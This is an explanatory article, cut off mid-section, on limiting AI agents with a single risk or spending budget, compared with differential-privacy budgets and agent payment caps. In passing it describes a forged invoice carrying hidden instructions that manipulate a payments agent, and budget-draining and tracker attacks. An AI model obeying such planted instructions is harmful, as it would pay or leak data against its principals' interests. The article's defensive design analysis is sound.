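# Governing an AI agent with a single risk or spending budget

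## What does it mean to give an AI agent one budget?

A budget for an AI agent is a limited amount of money, computing cost or risk that the agent's actions use up. When it runs out, the agent must stop or ask before continuing. Companies already limit what their agents cost to run. In 2026 several researchers proposed limiting harm in the same way. Each email, deletion or payment would use up part of a single allowance, much as each query to a protected database uses up part of a privacy budget. One number would then replace a long list of permissions, though how well it could do so depends on which permissions are on the list.

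### What an agent may do

Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes how an agent works. A language model reads its input text and proposes an action, which consists of an operation name ("read", "transfer funds") and some details. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model proposes its next action. Nobody fixes the sequence of actions in advance. An agent can also split a task and pass the pieces to other agents, known as subagents. An agent's principal is whoever it acts for, so an agent with subagents is itself a principal.

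A small firm that sells and repairs boilers might have an office agent that answers the mail and has two subagents. The records agent may read customer records but may not pay anyone. The payments agent may pay out 500 dollars but may not read customer records. This split limits the damage if something goes wrong. A forged invoice with hidden instructions might trick the payments agent into making a bad payment, but it can't get that agent to leak a customer's file.

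An agent's latitude is everything it may do without asking. For the two subagents it looks like this:

| Side of latitude | Records agent | Payments agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | none | 500 dollars in all |
| Data | all customer records | no customer records |
| Reversibility | may change nothing | may make payments, which are hard to recover |
| Outside parties | none | suppliers and customers |
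| Duration | one working day | one working day |
| Right to delegate | none | none |

Other lists are longer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) names eleven characteristics of a task that matter when delegating it, including how hard the result is to check. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, adds the agent's exposure to outside systems that might send it malicious text.

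An agent's risk and autonomy don't rise and fall together. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls for risk and for autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was healthy scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. The scores are a model's estimates, made one call at a time, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were tests. They are still good enough to show that an agent can work almost unsupervised on harmless tasks and under close instruction on riskier ones.

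### Trust has parts too

Asking how far the firm trusts each agent doesn't get around the list, because that question also has several parts. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) model the decision to delegate as depending on the agent's alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's), its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (which choices it has the means to face).

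Reach is the least familiar of these, and they isolate it with a toy case. Alice can take or leave three gambles, the best of which is worth 2 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and aims, but he can also take two other gambles, worth 2.5 and 5. Alice should let Bob choose because he has better options. If the extra gambles were worse, it might be better for her not to let him choose.

Their main result is that the alignment required depends on how much the principal delegates. To be willing to delegate any decision whatever, she would have to agree with the agent's preferences between acts once she learned what it believed and wanted, which is close to perfect alignment. For a limited class of decisions the requirement is much weaker, and an agent with somewhat different aims can be well worth using. The model assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which real language models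 may not do, so it's best read as a benchmark. But the point carries over to the boiler firm, where the owner can learn little from the payments agent's good record with invoices about what it would do with a list of home addresses.

Agents also differ in how much supervision they get. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, ranks agents on five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator who does the planning. At higher levels the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver, and finally an observer who can only watch or hit the off switch. The essay distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent holds. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has high autonomy and low agency.

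IMDA draws the same distinction with two software agents. One may search and read any file on its own but may not write anything. The other may browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. There seems to be no answer to which agent has more latitude.

### Grants that have no ranking

In mathematics, a total order ranks every pair of different items, as size does for whole numbers. A partial order ranks only some pairs.

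Permissions form a partial order if one grant counts as no wider than another only when it is not wider in any respect. *DelegateGuard* (2026), an access-control design for agents that delegate, uses a rule of this kind. It compares grants by purpose, data labels, permitted operations, where data may go, and how many further times the holder may delegate. For example, an agent that may send results only to the user and to internal systems can't create a subagent that may send them to an outside web address, no matter how little else the subagent may do.

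Even one side of the comparison can take some judgement. In an example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, reading customer case 123 is obviously narrower than reading all support records. But software can apply that fact only after someone has defined how to compare the two.

In the boiler firm, the office agent's grant is wider than either subagent's, because it must hold any permission it passes on. An agent with no permissions would rank below both subagents. The records agent and the payments agent can't be ranked against each other, because each may do something the other may not.

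Suppose each grant gets a number, with wider grants getting higher numbers. Access to the records counts as 300 points and each dollar as one point, ignoring the other sides of the grants. The records agent then gets 300, the payments agent 500 and the office agent 800. The office agent correctly ranks highest, but the payments agent now ranks above the records agent, which nobody had decided. If access to the records counts as 700 points instead, those two switch places, though neither agent has changed. Setting it at 500 doesn't help, because the tie makes access to every customer's file worth exactly 500 dollars. No choice of points avoids the problem, because any choice ranks or equates two grants that aren't comparable.

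A forced ranking sometimes does little harm. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT request on the severity of a mistake, on reversibility and on whether a person could realistically review the work. The company then sorted the requests into three tiers. Its agent handles password resets by itself, but needs an engineer's approval to correct links between systems. Production deployments are in the highest-risk tier. Dayos had to weigh severity against reversibility to set these tiers, but a tier only determines how closely people supervise a request. The agent can't gain permission for a deployment by skipping fifty password resets.

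A single budget permits that kind of trade, so it must specify how much each action counts relative to the others, such as how many password resets equal one deployment. A ranking of actions from mild to serious doesn't provide those amounts.

### Budget, ceiling, charge, ledger and score

The payments agent's 500 dollars could be a ceiling or a budget. A ceiling is a fixed upper limit on a single action or grant, and use doesn't reduce it. With a ceiling of 500 dollars per payment, the agent could make twenty payments of 499 dollars and send out 9,980 dollars without breaking a rule. A budget shrinks with use, so after one payment of 499 dollars, one dollar remains. In the boiler firm's case, the 500 dollars is a budget.

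The amount that an action takes from the budget is its charge. The ledger is the record, kept outside the agent, of past charges and of what remains. If $B$ is the budget, $s$ the total charged so far and $c(a)$ the charge for action $a$, then the action may go ahead only if

$$s + c(a) \le B.$$

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies this test to risk. A trusted program beneath the agent sets each charge and tracks the balance, so a manipulated model can't understate how much of the budget it is about to use.

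It matters that the ledger sits outside the agent, and products that use the word "budget" differ on this. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The model receives the countdown and adjusts its work to fit, but the limit is advisory. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a different Anthropic feature, in which the platform adds up the token cost of every thread in a session and pauses the session at the limit. Only this second feature is a budget in the sense used here, because the platform enforces the limit.

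How long the ledger lasts also matters. The software company Docker warns that a cost limit that resets with every message "would not be a ceiling at all". In the vocabulary above, it would be a ceiling on each message but not a budget. Docker's limit covers a whole session, and spending by subagents counts toward it. Restarting the server resets the count to zero.

Trust scores resemble budgets but work differently. A Microsoft agent toolkit, for example, scores agents out of 1,000 and reserves full system access for those with 900 or more. An agent loses points if it gives no positive signals for a while, so idleness lowers its score, whereas it wouldn't reduce a budget. Taking actions also doesn't use up the score. An agent with 950 points could delete a thousand files and still have 950, unless the deletions counted as evidence against it. A score can help decide which agents get a budget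 and how large it should be, but it doesn't limit an agent's total risk or spending.

Scores have the same problem with unlike quantities. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing agents, combines ten component scores into one weighted total between 0 and 100. But if security or either of two other critical components scores 29.9 or below, the total can't exceed 30. Without this cap, good planning could make up for terrible security.

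### Three budgets with one name

"Agent budget" can refer to the cost of running the agent, to the money it pays other people, or to the risk it creates.

Budgets for AI agents most often limit running costs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, running up a bill of 47,000 dollars. A cap on computing cost would have stopped them early, but a cap on payments wouldn't have, because the agents weren't making any payments themselves; the bill was for use of the models.

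Harmful actions can also use very little computing. The payments agent could send 500 dollars to a fraudster with a trivial amount of computing. The office agent could email the whole customer list to a stranger with almost no computing and without spending any money. Only a risk budget would count the email, and only if someone had set an amount to deduct for emails of that kind.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026), a proposal for agents that create many subagents, accounts for computing and risk separately. Subagents try out different lines of work inside a sealed environment, and the system draws on the risk budget only when one of them is about to do something irreversible outside it. A line of work that the system cancels before then has used computing but none of the risk budget.

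The term "budget" doesn't have a settled meaning here yet. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes an "autonomy budget" for software agents that groups money with computing, treats risk separately, and adds the attention of the people who must review the work. For the boiler firm, that attention could easily be the scarcest item, since the owner can check only so many messages in a day.

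The main argument for merging all of this into a scalar budget, a single number that covers every kind of action, is that it is easy to enforce. Whether the action is an email or a bank transfer, the system adds one amount to a running total and compares the total with the limit. Subagents can share the budget, and an owner can understand it without reading a page of permissions. The alternative is a vector budget, which has several separate allowances that can't be substituted for one another, so the owner has more limits to set.

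A single budget requires someone to decide how many units to charge for each action. A payment has an invoice to supply a figure, though that figure isn't the same as the likely loss, and reading a customer's file has no invoice at all. Suppose the firm gives the office agent 500 units, charges one unit per dollar and one unit per file, and drops its other limits. The agent may then pay out 500 dollars, read 500 files, or do some of each. At ten units per file, it may read only 50. If the right charge was 100 units per file, both settings are far too loose, but the ledger will still balance. Mohammadi says explicitly that the ledger can guarantee that declared charges stay within the budget, but that real losses stay within it only if the charges are right.

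## Why can privacy loss be added up into one budget?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what anyone can learn about any one of them. Each published statistic uses up part of a privacy budget. A single budget works about as well here as it does anywhere, because mathematicians can prove how much of it each statistic should use instead of estimating the amount.

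### A coin toss and a definition

Suppose the boiler firm wants to know how many of its customers have skipped their yearly safety check, which some of them would rather not admit. It asks each customer to toss a coin in private. If the coin lands heads, the customer answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the customer tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who skipped the check then has a 75% chance of saying "yes", compared with 25% for someone who didn't. If 20% of customers skipped the check, about 35% will say "yes", so the firm can still estimate the total from the share of "yes" answers.

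A single "yes" proves little, because a customer who skipped the check is only three times as likely to give that answer as one who didn't. An observer who was 50% sure that this customer skipped it should now be 75% sure, and an observer who started at 10% should move to 25%.

Differential privacy limits that factor of three. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, call two databases neighbours if they differ in at most one entry. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

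$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

When $\delta$ is zero, no output can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with one database as with the other. In the coin example $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, so epsilon is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. An epsilon of 0 means the output reveals nothing about the person, and an epsilon of 0.1 limits that ratio to about 1.105. Delta is roughly the chance that the privacy loss exceeds epsilon.

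The firm could also keep true records and add noise to its answers. Suppose someone asks how many customers skipped the check. One person's record can change that count by at most 1. The system adds a random number $z$ from the Laplace distribution, a curve that peaks sharply at zero and has height proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$. Changing one record shifts the curve sideways by at most 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the answer uses $\varepsilon$ of the privacy budget. When epsilon is 0.1, the noise averages 10 in size, so a true count of 200 might come out as 191 or 212. When epsilon is 1, the noise averages 1.

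### Why epsilons add

If the firm asks the same customer the same question twice, with fresh coin flips each time, two "yes" answers are nine times as likely from someone who skipped the check as from someone who didn't. An observer who started at even odds should then be 90% sure that the customer skipped it. Each answer contributes a factor of three. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total epsilon is 2.20.

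The general proof takes one line. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the answers to two queries with charges $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, and let $\delta$ be zero. Then

$$P[a_1, a_2 \mid x] = P[a_1 \mid x]\,P[a_2 \mid x, a_1] \le e^{\varepsilon_1} P[a_1 \mid x'] \cdot e^{\varepsilon_2} P[a_2 \mid x', a_1] = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2} P[a_1, a_2 \mid x'].$$

This is basic composition, and it extends to any number of queries. The second query may depend on the first answer, because the second query's bound holds whatever the first answer was. The ledger only has to add up the epsilons and refuse any query that would take the total over the budget.

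Cook, in *What is a privacy budget?*, compares the budget to a dollar, which could buy one question at 30 cents and seven at 10 cents. Asking the same question again normally uses more of the budget, because averaging many noisy answers would cancel out the noise. But a system that stores its first answer can repeat it without using any more. Further calculations on a published answer also use none of the budget, provided they don't go back to the data.

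*DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule for queries on separate parts of a database, where the total is the largest charge, not the sum. If the firm publishes one count for its northern customers and another for its southern ones, each customer's record affects only one count, so the total is the larger of the two charges.

### A lower total for many queries

Basic composition allows for the worst case, in which every answer gives the strongest possible evidence for the truth about the same person. Because the noise is random, some answers will give evidence against the truth instead. The total loss therefore behaves like a random walk, whose spread grows with the square root of the number of answers. It also drifts upward slightly, because on average the answers favor the truth.

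Advanced composition uses this fact in return for a small chance of failure. For $k$ queries that each cost $\varepsilon$, with no delta of their own, Rogers and colleagues give the total as

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For 100 queries at an epsilon of 0.1 each, with $\delta$ set at 0.00001, advanced composition gives a total epsilon of 5.85, the sum of a drift term of 1.05 and a square-root term of 4.80. Basic composition gives 10. Because epsilon is an exponent, an observer's odds could shift by a factor of about 350 under the advanced bound and about 22,000 under the basic one.

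| Queries at epsilon 0.1 | Basic total | Advanced total (delta 0.00001) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.69 |

The advanced formula gives the worse bound for ten queries and becomes the better one only at 29. Both bounds are valid, so an analyst who fixes the number of queries and the privacy loss of each in advance can use whichever is lower. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) gives a tighter version of the advanced formula that lowers the total for 100 queries to about 5.30.

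### Choosing the charges along the way

The advanced formula lets the analyst choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but the analyst must fix the number of questions and the privacy loss allowed for each one before starting. Few people work like that, and an AI agent exploring a database wouldn't either. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps asking questions until an answer exceeds some threshold. Nobody can assign that program an epsilon in advance, because it might run for a very long time.

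They define two devices for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget, checks each new privacy loss, and halts the analysis before the total can exceed the budget. A privacy odometer keeps a running upper limit on the loss so far, without a preset budget. That limit must hold at every moment with high probability.

Adding up the epsilons works for both the filter and the odometer, even if the analyst chooses each epsilon along the way. The advanced formula can fail when epsilons are chosen this way, because it holds with high probability after a fixed number of steps, and an analyst who watches the answers can stop just when the random walk has strayed unusually far. Rogers and colleagues repaired the filter, but its bound is looser by a constant factor. They also proved that an odometer's bound must sometimes be slightly looser than the filter's. Their odometer loses at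 most a factor of $\sqrt{\log\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of records, which is about 1.7 for a billion records.

The constant in their filter was large enough to make it impractical. Whitehouse and colleagues removed that problem by tracking the sum of the squared charges instead of the number of queries. If the queries have no delta of their own, the analyst may continue as long as

$$\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\sum \varepsilon_i^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum \varepsilon_i^2 \le \varepsilon,$$

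where the sums include the next query. With a budget of 5.30 and a delta of 0.00001, the squares may add up to 1. That is enough for 100 queries at 0.1, or for 400 queries at 0.05. An analyst could also ask 50 at 0.1, find the results unclear, and decide only then to ask 200 cheaper and noisier ones. This freedom costs almost nothing compared with fixing everything in advance.

### When one number is a help

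A single number per query is a crude summary of what the query reveals. Gaussian differential privacy, a common alternative to epsilon, uses a number $\mu$ that measures how hard it is to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are $\mu$ apart. Suppose a procedure usually outputs pure noise but occasionally adds a person's value to it. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, point out that $\mu$ is the same however rarely the procedure uses the value, even though rare use ought to reveal much less than using it every time.

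Exact accounting avoids this overestimate by recording the whole privacy loss distribution, meaning every size of loss a query can cause and how likely each is. But these distributions have only a partial order, like the permissions of the records agent and the payments agent. Two queries can each be more revealing than the other for some purposes.

Regehr and colleagues show how this can defeat a filter. Suppose an analyst asks question A and may then ask either A again or question B. The filter checks the plans "A then A" and "A then B", and both fit the budget. But the analyst can wait for the first answer before choosing the second question. A will be the more revealing follow-up after some answers and B after others, so this strategy can reveal more than either plan the filter checked. This can't happen when privacy loss is measured by a single number for each question, because the same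 follow-up is then more revealing whatever the first answer, and the filter has already checked the plan that contains it.

Their main theorem covers filters that add up exact privacy losses and compare the total with the budget. Apart from some degenerate queries that nobody uses in practice, such a filter keeps the true loss within every possible budget only if all the losses, including those of combined queries, are totally ordered. Nearly every realistic set of queries violates this condition. But for the usual budgets in epsilon and delta, and for queries that treat the two databases symmetrically, the true loss exceeds the intended one by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of queries.

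Part of the waste is avoidable. Regehr and colleagues describe a filter that stores the remaining budget as a Gaussian $\mu$ but calculates each deduction from the query's exact privacy loss. When queries are small and the budget is large, it allows on average about 1.57 times as many pure epsilon queries as the standard Gaussian filter.

So besides being convenient, a scalar budget makes a simple running total safe against an analyst who adapts. Some queries use up more of the budget than they should, but this is acceptable because epsilon and $\mu$ are upper bounds, and rounding them up wastes budget without breaking the guarantee. The boiler firm's budget had no such guarantee because its charge of one unit per customer file wasn't an upper bound on anything.

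### What the ledger can rely on

The definition of differential privacy gives every question's privacy loss the same unit. The losses from a question about someone's age and a question about their income are both logarithms of the same kind of ratio, so nobody had to decide how the two compare. An agent's budget has no such definition for comparing an email with a bank transfer.

The bound also holds against any observer, no matter what other databases they have, how much computing power they can buy, or whom they work with. By contrast, the harm from a leaked customer list depends heavily on who receives it.

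The amount deducted from the privacy budget for each question depends on the noise that the system adds, so an analyst can't reduce it by calling the question harmless. Mohammadi's trusted program also prevents the spender from setting the deductions, but there is no theorem to check them against.

Finally, the filter's guarantee on total privacy loss holds even if a hostile analyst reads every answer and designs the next query to do the most damage. With agents, by contrast, one action often changes how much harm the next can do. Reading a file is fairly safe until the agent also gets permission to send email. A budget on the chance of an accident has some of these properties, because probabilities also have a fixed unit.

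### Choosing epsilon for a census

The theory doesn't determine how large the budget should be. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) describes the choice as a range from perfect privacy at an epsilon of zero to perfect accuracy at infinity. According to its notice *New DAS Phase*, the bureau left the decision for the 2020 US Census to a committee of senior career executives.

The bureau published several sets of test data, made by running the new system on the 2010 census, so that outsiders could check them. Its later budgets were much larger:

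| Data | Persons | Housing units | Total epsilon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First four test releases | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Test release of April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The April figures followed more than 600 experimental runs, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). As that title suggests, the bureau wanted the data to be accurate enough for drawing electoral districts. It set the final values on June 8, 2021. According to the bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021), most of the last increase went to counts of total population and of race by ethnicity, for small areas called block groups and for larger areas.

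In *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish two ways to manage the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. A privacy-first system fixes the budget and returns the most accurate answer it allows, while a utility-first system fixes the accuracy and uses as little of the budget as it can. The census looks much closer to utility-first. The bureau had a budget at every stage, but kept raising it as it tuned the system for accuracy.

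An epsilon of 17.14 allows an observer's odds to shift by a factor of about 28 million. Steven Ruggles, a demographer who had criticised the accuracy of earlier versions, now criticised the privacy protection. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he said in the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*. Alabama was suing to stop the bureau from using differential privacy on the redistricting data, arguing that the numbers would be inaccurate.

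Even a perfectly enforced privacy budget guarantees little if it is too large. According to Küchler and colleagues, the mathematical guarantee against a worst-case attacker stops meaning much at an epsilon of about 7. That doesn't show that anyone can recover people's census answers. In some settings, notably machine learning, the best known attacks fall well short of the worst case once the attacker faces realistic limits, but the protection then comes from those limits rather than from the mathematical guarantee.

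The privacy-loss budget of 19.61 covered only the census's redistricting data, and the bureau later chose separate settings for the next major release.

### Budgets that start again

Apple uses differential privacy to collect statistics from people's devices, adding noise before the data leaves the device. It limits the privacy loss for each day separately, which section 1 calls a ceiling rather than a budget. If a device may lose 1 unit of epsilon a day, its possible loss after a year is 365 units under basic composition.

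*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) examined the configuration and report files on Apple's devices. The researchers praised Apple for using differential privacy and for its safeguards against abuse, but objected that Apple could raise the permitted daily privacy loss without telling anyone. They found that it had risen by at least 29 in test versions of iOS 11. For emoji statistics, the privacy parameter had risen from 1 to 2 per record, and the maximum number of records in a report from one to ten, so the sum over a full report rose from 1 to 20. The researchers asked Apple to publish its code and let users see and adjust the rate of privacy loss.

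Resetting a privacy budget can do practical harm. Küchler and colleagues cite later research that used repeated observations to expose sensitive information from Apple's data collection. A reset is safe only if nobody can link one day's reports to the next day's.

### Releases that don't add up

Even organisations that never reset a budget can lose track of their total. Küchler and colleagues found that organisations usually report each differentially private release separately. They illustrate the problem with an attack on two machine-learning models trained on the same people's data. If attacking either model alone makes an observer 75% sure that someone's data was in the training set, combining the two results makes the observer 90% sure. These are the same odds as in the coin example, and separate ledgers for the two models would not show the increase.

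Published epsilons often can't be added up because their guarantees protect against different changes to the database. Researchers call the change the privacy unit. It could be the removal of everything about a person, or only of what they did in one month. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published statistics on who views its pages and who edits them. Each release had a reasonable guarantee, but the two used different definitions of a user, time periods and geographic groupings.

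A single global budget is hard to set because different releases need different values of epsilon. Training a machine-learning model may need an epsilon far too generous for a single count, while an epsilon suited to counts would leave the model useless. Küchler and colleagues therefore built DPolicy, which checks each release against many limits at once. One limit might cover everything the organisation publishes, another only its public releases, and another a single sensitive attribute such as income. DPolicy generates these limits from a short set of policies and deletes any that another limit already implies. The limit on single attributes matters because some methods of producing synthetic data can use the same attribute repeatedly, so that it accounts for most of the loss while the overall total stays within its limit.

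Some organisations need several privacy limits even though every privacy loss has the same mathematical form and they aren't comparing privacy with money or deleted files.

### Attackers who use up a shared budget

Attackers can also target a budget that several parties share. *Big Bird* (2025) concerns a proposed web standard for measuring whether advertisements work. Websites request statistics based on people's browsing, and a budget limits the total privacy loss. An attacker with many fake identities could use up the budget and leave honest websites with no answers, without learning anything of value. *Big Bird* claims to be the first system to treat a privacy budget as a target for this kind of sabotage.

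Its remedy uses quotas to stop one group of websites from using up the whole budget. Ordinary quotas count requests, but that doesn't fit well here because the charge depends on how much of a person's data contributes to an answer. Even without quotas, the privacy guarantee survives the attack, but the system stops being useful. The same could happen to an agent if strangers can trigger charges to its budget. For example, anyone able to send the boiler firm's office agent a thousand messages that need a reply might be able to stop it working by lunchtime.

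### Chrome's Privacy Budget

Google made the best-known attempt to put different kinds of signals on a single privacy scale, for its Chrome browser. Websites can recognise a browser without cookies by combining details such as its language, screen size and fonts, which is called fingerprinting. Few of these details identify anyone on their own, but the combination often does. *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (Rescorla, 2021), an analysis for Firefox maker Mozilla, cites a sample of more than 2 million users in which 33.6% had a unique fingerprint.

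Chrome's developers proposed to give each website a budget of identifying information. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, called this its "overarching strategy" against fingerprinting. The browser maker would first measure how much each signal reveals, in bits. A value shared by half of all users carries 1 bit, and a value shared by one user in 1,024 carries 10. A website could read signals until it used up its budget. According to Chrome's developer page, the browser might then return an error, a vague answer or the same answer for everyone, or might stop the page from storing or sending data. Signals that every website receives automatically would count as already read. Video calls and 3D games might never fit within the budget, so users could let those sites exceed it.

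The signals at least had a common unit, since information from a font or a screen can be measured in bits. That wasn't enough, partly because the number of bits a signal reveals depends on the user. Suppose 99.9% of browsers have one setting and 0.1% have another. The setting reveals about 0.01 bits on average, but about 10 bits for the few people with the rare value. Deducting the average from the budget would badly understate the loss for the people who are easiest to identify. To deduct the true amount for each value, the browser would have to carry a large table of frequencies and keep it up to date.

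The bits can't simply be added either, because signals can overlap. Rescorla's example is a screen's width and height, which the proposal might count separately even though anyone who knows one can usually guess the other. He also lists the information in seven signals that Firefox sends with every request, from 9.8 bits for the text that names the browser and its version down to 1.2 bits for the operating platform, which is part of that same text. The seven figures total 25.7 bits, but common estimates for everything a browser reveals are only 18 to 20 bits.

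Overcounting by that much matters because the budget has to be small. There are about $2^{32}$, or 4 billion, internet users. If a website learns 20 bits about an average user, it still can't tell them apart from the rest of a group of 4,096. Rescorla thought that groups should contain at least 256 people, which limits the budget to 24 bits. If the bits from each signal were simply added, a website would exceed that limit before running any code of its own. Calculating the true total would require the joint distribution of all the signals, which Rescorla considered impractical to collect or distribute.

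There was also no good way to assign the budget. Snyder and Livshits had raised this problem for the rival browser Brave in *Brave, Fingerprinting, and Privacy Budgets*, before Mozilla's analysis. If each web domain gets its own budget, a tracker can register ten domains, do a tenth of the fingerprinting from each and combine the results. If everything on a page shares one budget, a single advertisement can use it up and break the rest of the page. Choosing how long the budget lasts is similarly difficult. A budget that resets after an hour gives little protection, but one that lasts for days can break a legitimate website that changes its features during that time.

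Even without an attacker, a page's behaviour would become hard to predict. Scripts don't always load in the same order, so a video call might work on one visit and fail on the next because another script used up the budget first. Developers would struggle to reproduce the fault.

The budget could even help trackers. Suppose there are 20 signals of equal size and a website may read 10 of them. On a user's first visit, the tracker reads a random 10. When the user returns, it tries all 20 and notes which ones still work. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 signals from 20, so the set that still works can serve as an identifier carrying more than 17 bits of information. Snyder and Livshits had noticed this weakness, and Rescorla worked out how the attack would work. The attack is possible because the tracker can both change the record of which signals were read and learn what is in it.

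Differential privacy handles most of these problems better because the system adds noise to each answer and knows exactly how much it added. Chrome planned to set its charges by estimating how much a true answer usually reveals. Snyder and Livshits added that a database can respond to heavy use with more and more noise, but a browser that did so would get worse over time.

Chrome's developer page said the proposal would not be enforced before 2024 and that no browser had implemented it. The proposal is no longer active. It would also have needed a way to hide users' internet addresses, which Rescorla noted are often enough to identify someone without any fingerprint. In October 2025, Google retired IP Protection, its project for hiding those addresses, along with much of its wider privacy programme. Google gave low adoption as a reason, BetaNews reported in *Google is retiring Privacy Sandbox*.

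### An agent's session

In one session, an AI agent may query a database, search documents, save notes and pass a summary to another agent. Lahjouji and Colaco list privacy accounting across such a session as an open problem. Measuring the privacy loss from each query separately isn't enough, because the losses add up over the session. Notes saved in one session can also appear in another, perhaps to a different user, so it isn't clear when the accounting should end.

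They call the lack of a way to combine different protections the most important technical gap. Differential privacy composes well with itself, but nobody has worked out how to combine an epsilon, a decision about who may open a file, and whatever protects a document search into a single guarantee for the whole session.

A privacy budget is hard to apply to an agent partly because many of the agent's ordinary tasks have no finite epsilon. If someone asks the boiler firm's records agent how many customers skipped their safety check, the system can add noise to the answer and prove a finite epsilon. If an engineer asks for the address of the next customer on the list, a noisy answer is useless. The true answer would never have appeared if the record had contained a different address, so the ratio in the definition is infinite, and a single lookup would exceed any privacy budget the firm could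 set.

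## What do spending caps on agents limit, and what do they miss?

A spending cap limits how much an AI agent may pay out or run up in costs. Money is easier to budget than privacy because every payment has an exact amount, while looking up one customer's address has no finite epsilon. Several companies launched or announced caps on agents' payments in 2026. A well-built cap limits how much money leaves an account, but an agent can still do a lot of damage without making a payment.

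### One payment, from request to approval

Suppose the boiler firm's payments agent needs to look up the price of a pump in an online database that charges 5 cents a search. It could pay through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. *Coinbase for Agents* (Maier, 2026) describes the steps. The agent requests the data, and the server replies with a price and the status code 402 ("Payment Required"). The agent then sends a signed authorisation for that amount. A third party called a facilitator checks the authorisation and settles the payment on a blockchain, and the server delivers the data. Confirmation takes about a fifth of a second, so a person couldn't practically approve each payment.

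A spending cap has to be checked before a payment is signed, because the seller can collect the money once it has a valid signature. Fireblocks, which provides digital wallets to companies, never gives the agent the private keys that sign payments. The agent must ask Fireblocks to sign each authorisation, and Fireblocks first checks it against a limit per purchase, a budget and a list of approved vendors. Large payments can also need a person's approval. If Fireblocks refuses to sign, the agent has no valid authorisation to send to the seller.

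Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, spreads the checking over several parties. It uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars, and won't be around when they go on sale. The purchase then works like this:

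1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one with the limits on what it may buy and one with the limits on payment. The user approves both on a screen that no language model controls.
2. When the tickets go on sale, the merchant signs a checkout that states the items and the price. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact checkout and payment.
3. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, compares the closed payment mandate with the user's limits. It releases a payment credential only if they match. The payment network may run the same check.
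4. The merchant compares the items with the user's limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout.

If the tickets cost 1,200 dollars, the purchase fails at step 3, before any money moves. If the agent has picked the wrong concert, the purchase should fail at step 4.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary program code must do all this checking, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. One rule still depends on the agent. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another unless it receives a rejection. Otherwise, it could buy several sets of tickets on one approval. A manipulated agent might ignore that rule, so the credential provider also needs a record of which mandates it has already accepted. Without that record, the 1,000 dollars would limit each purchase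 but not the total. For repeated payments, AP2's *Payment Mandate* provides a separate limit on the total.

### What the products limit besides the amount

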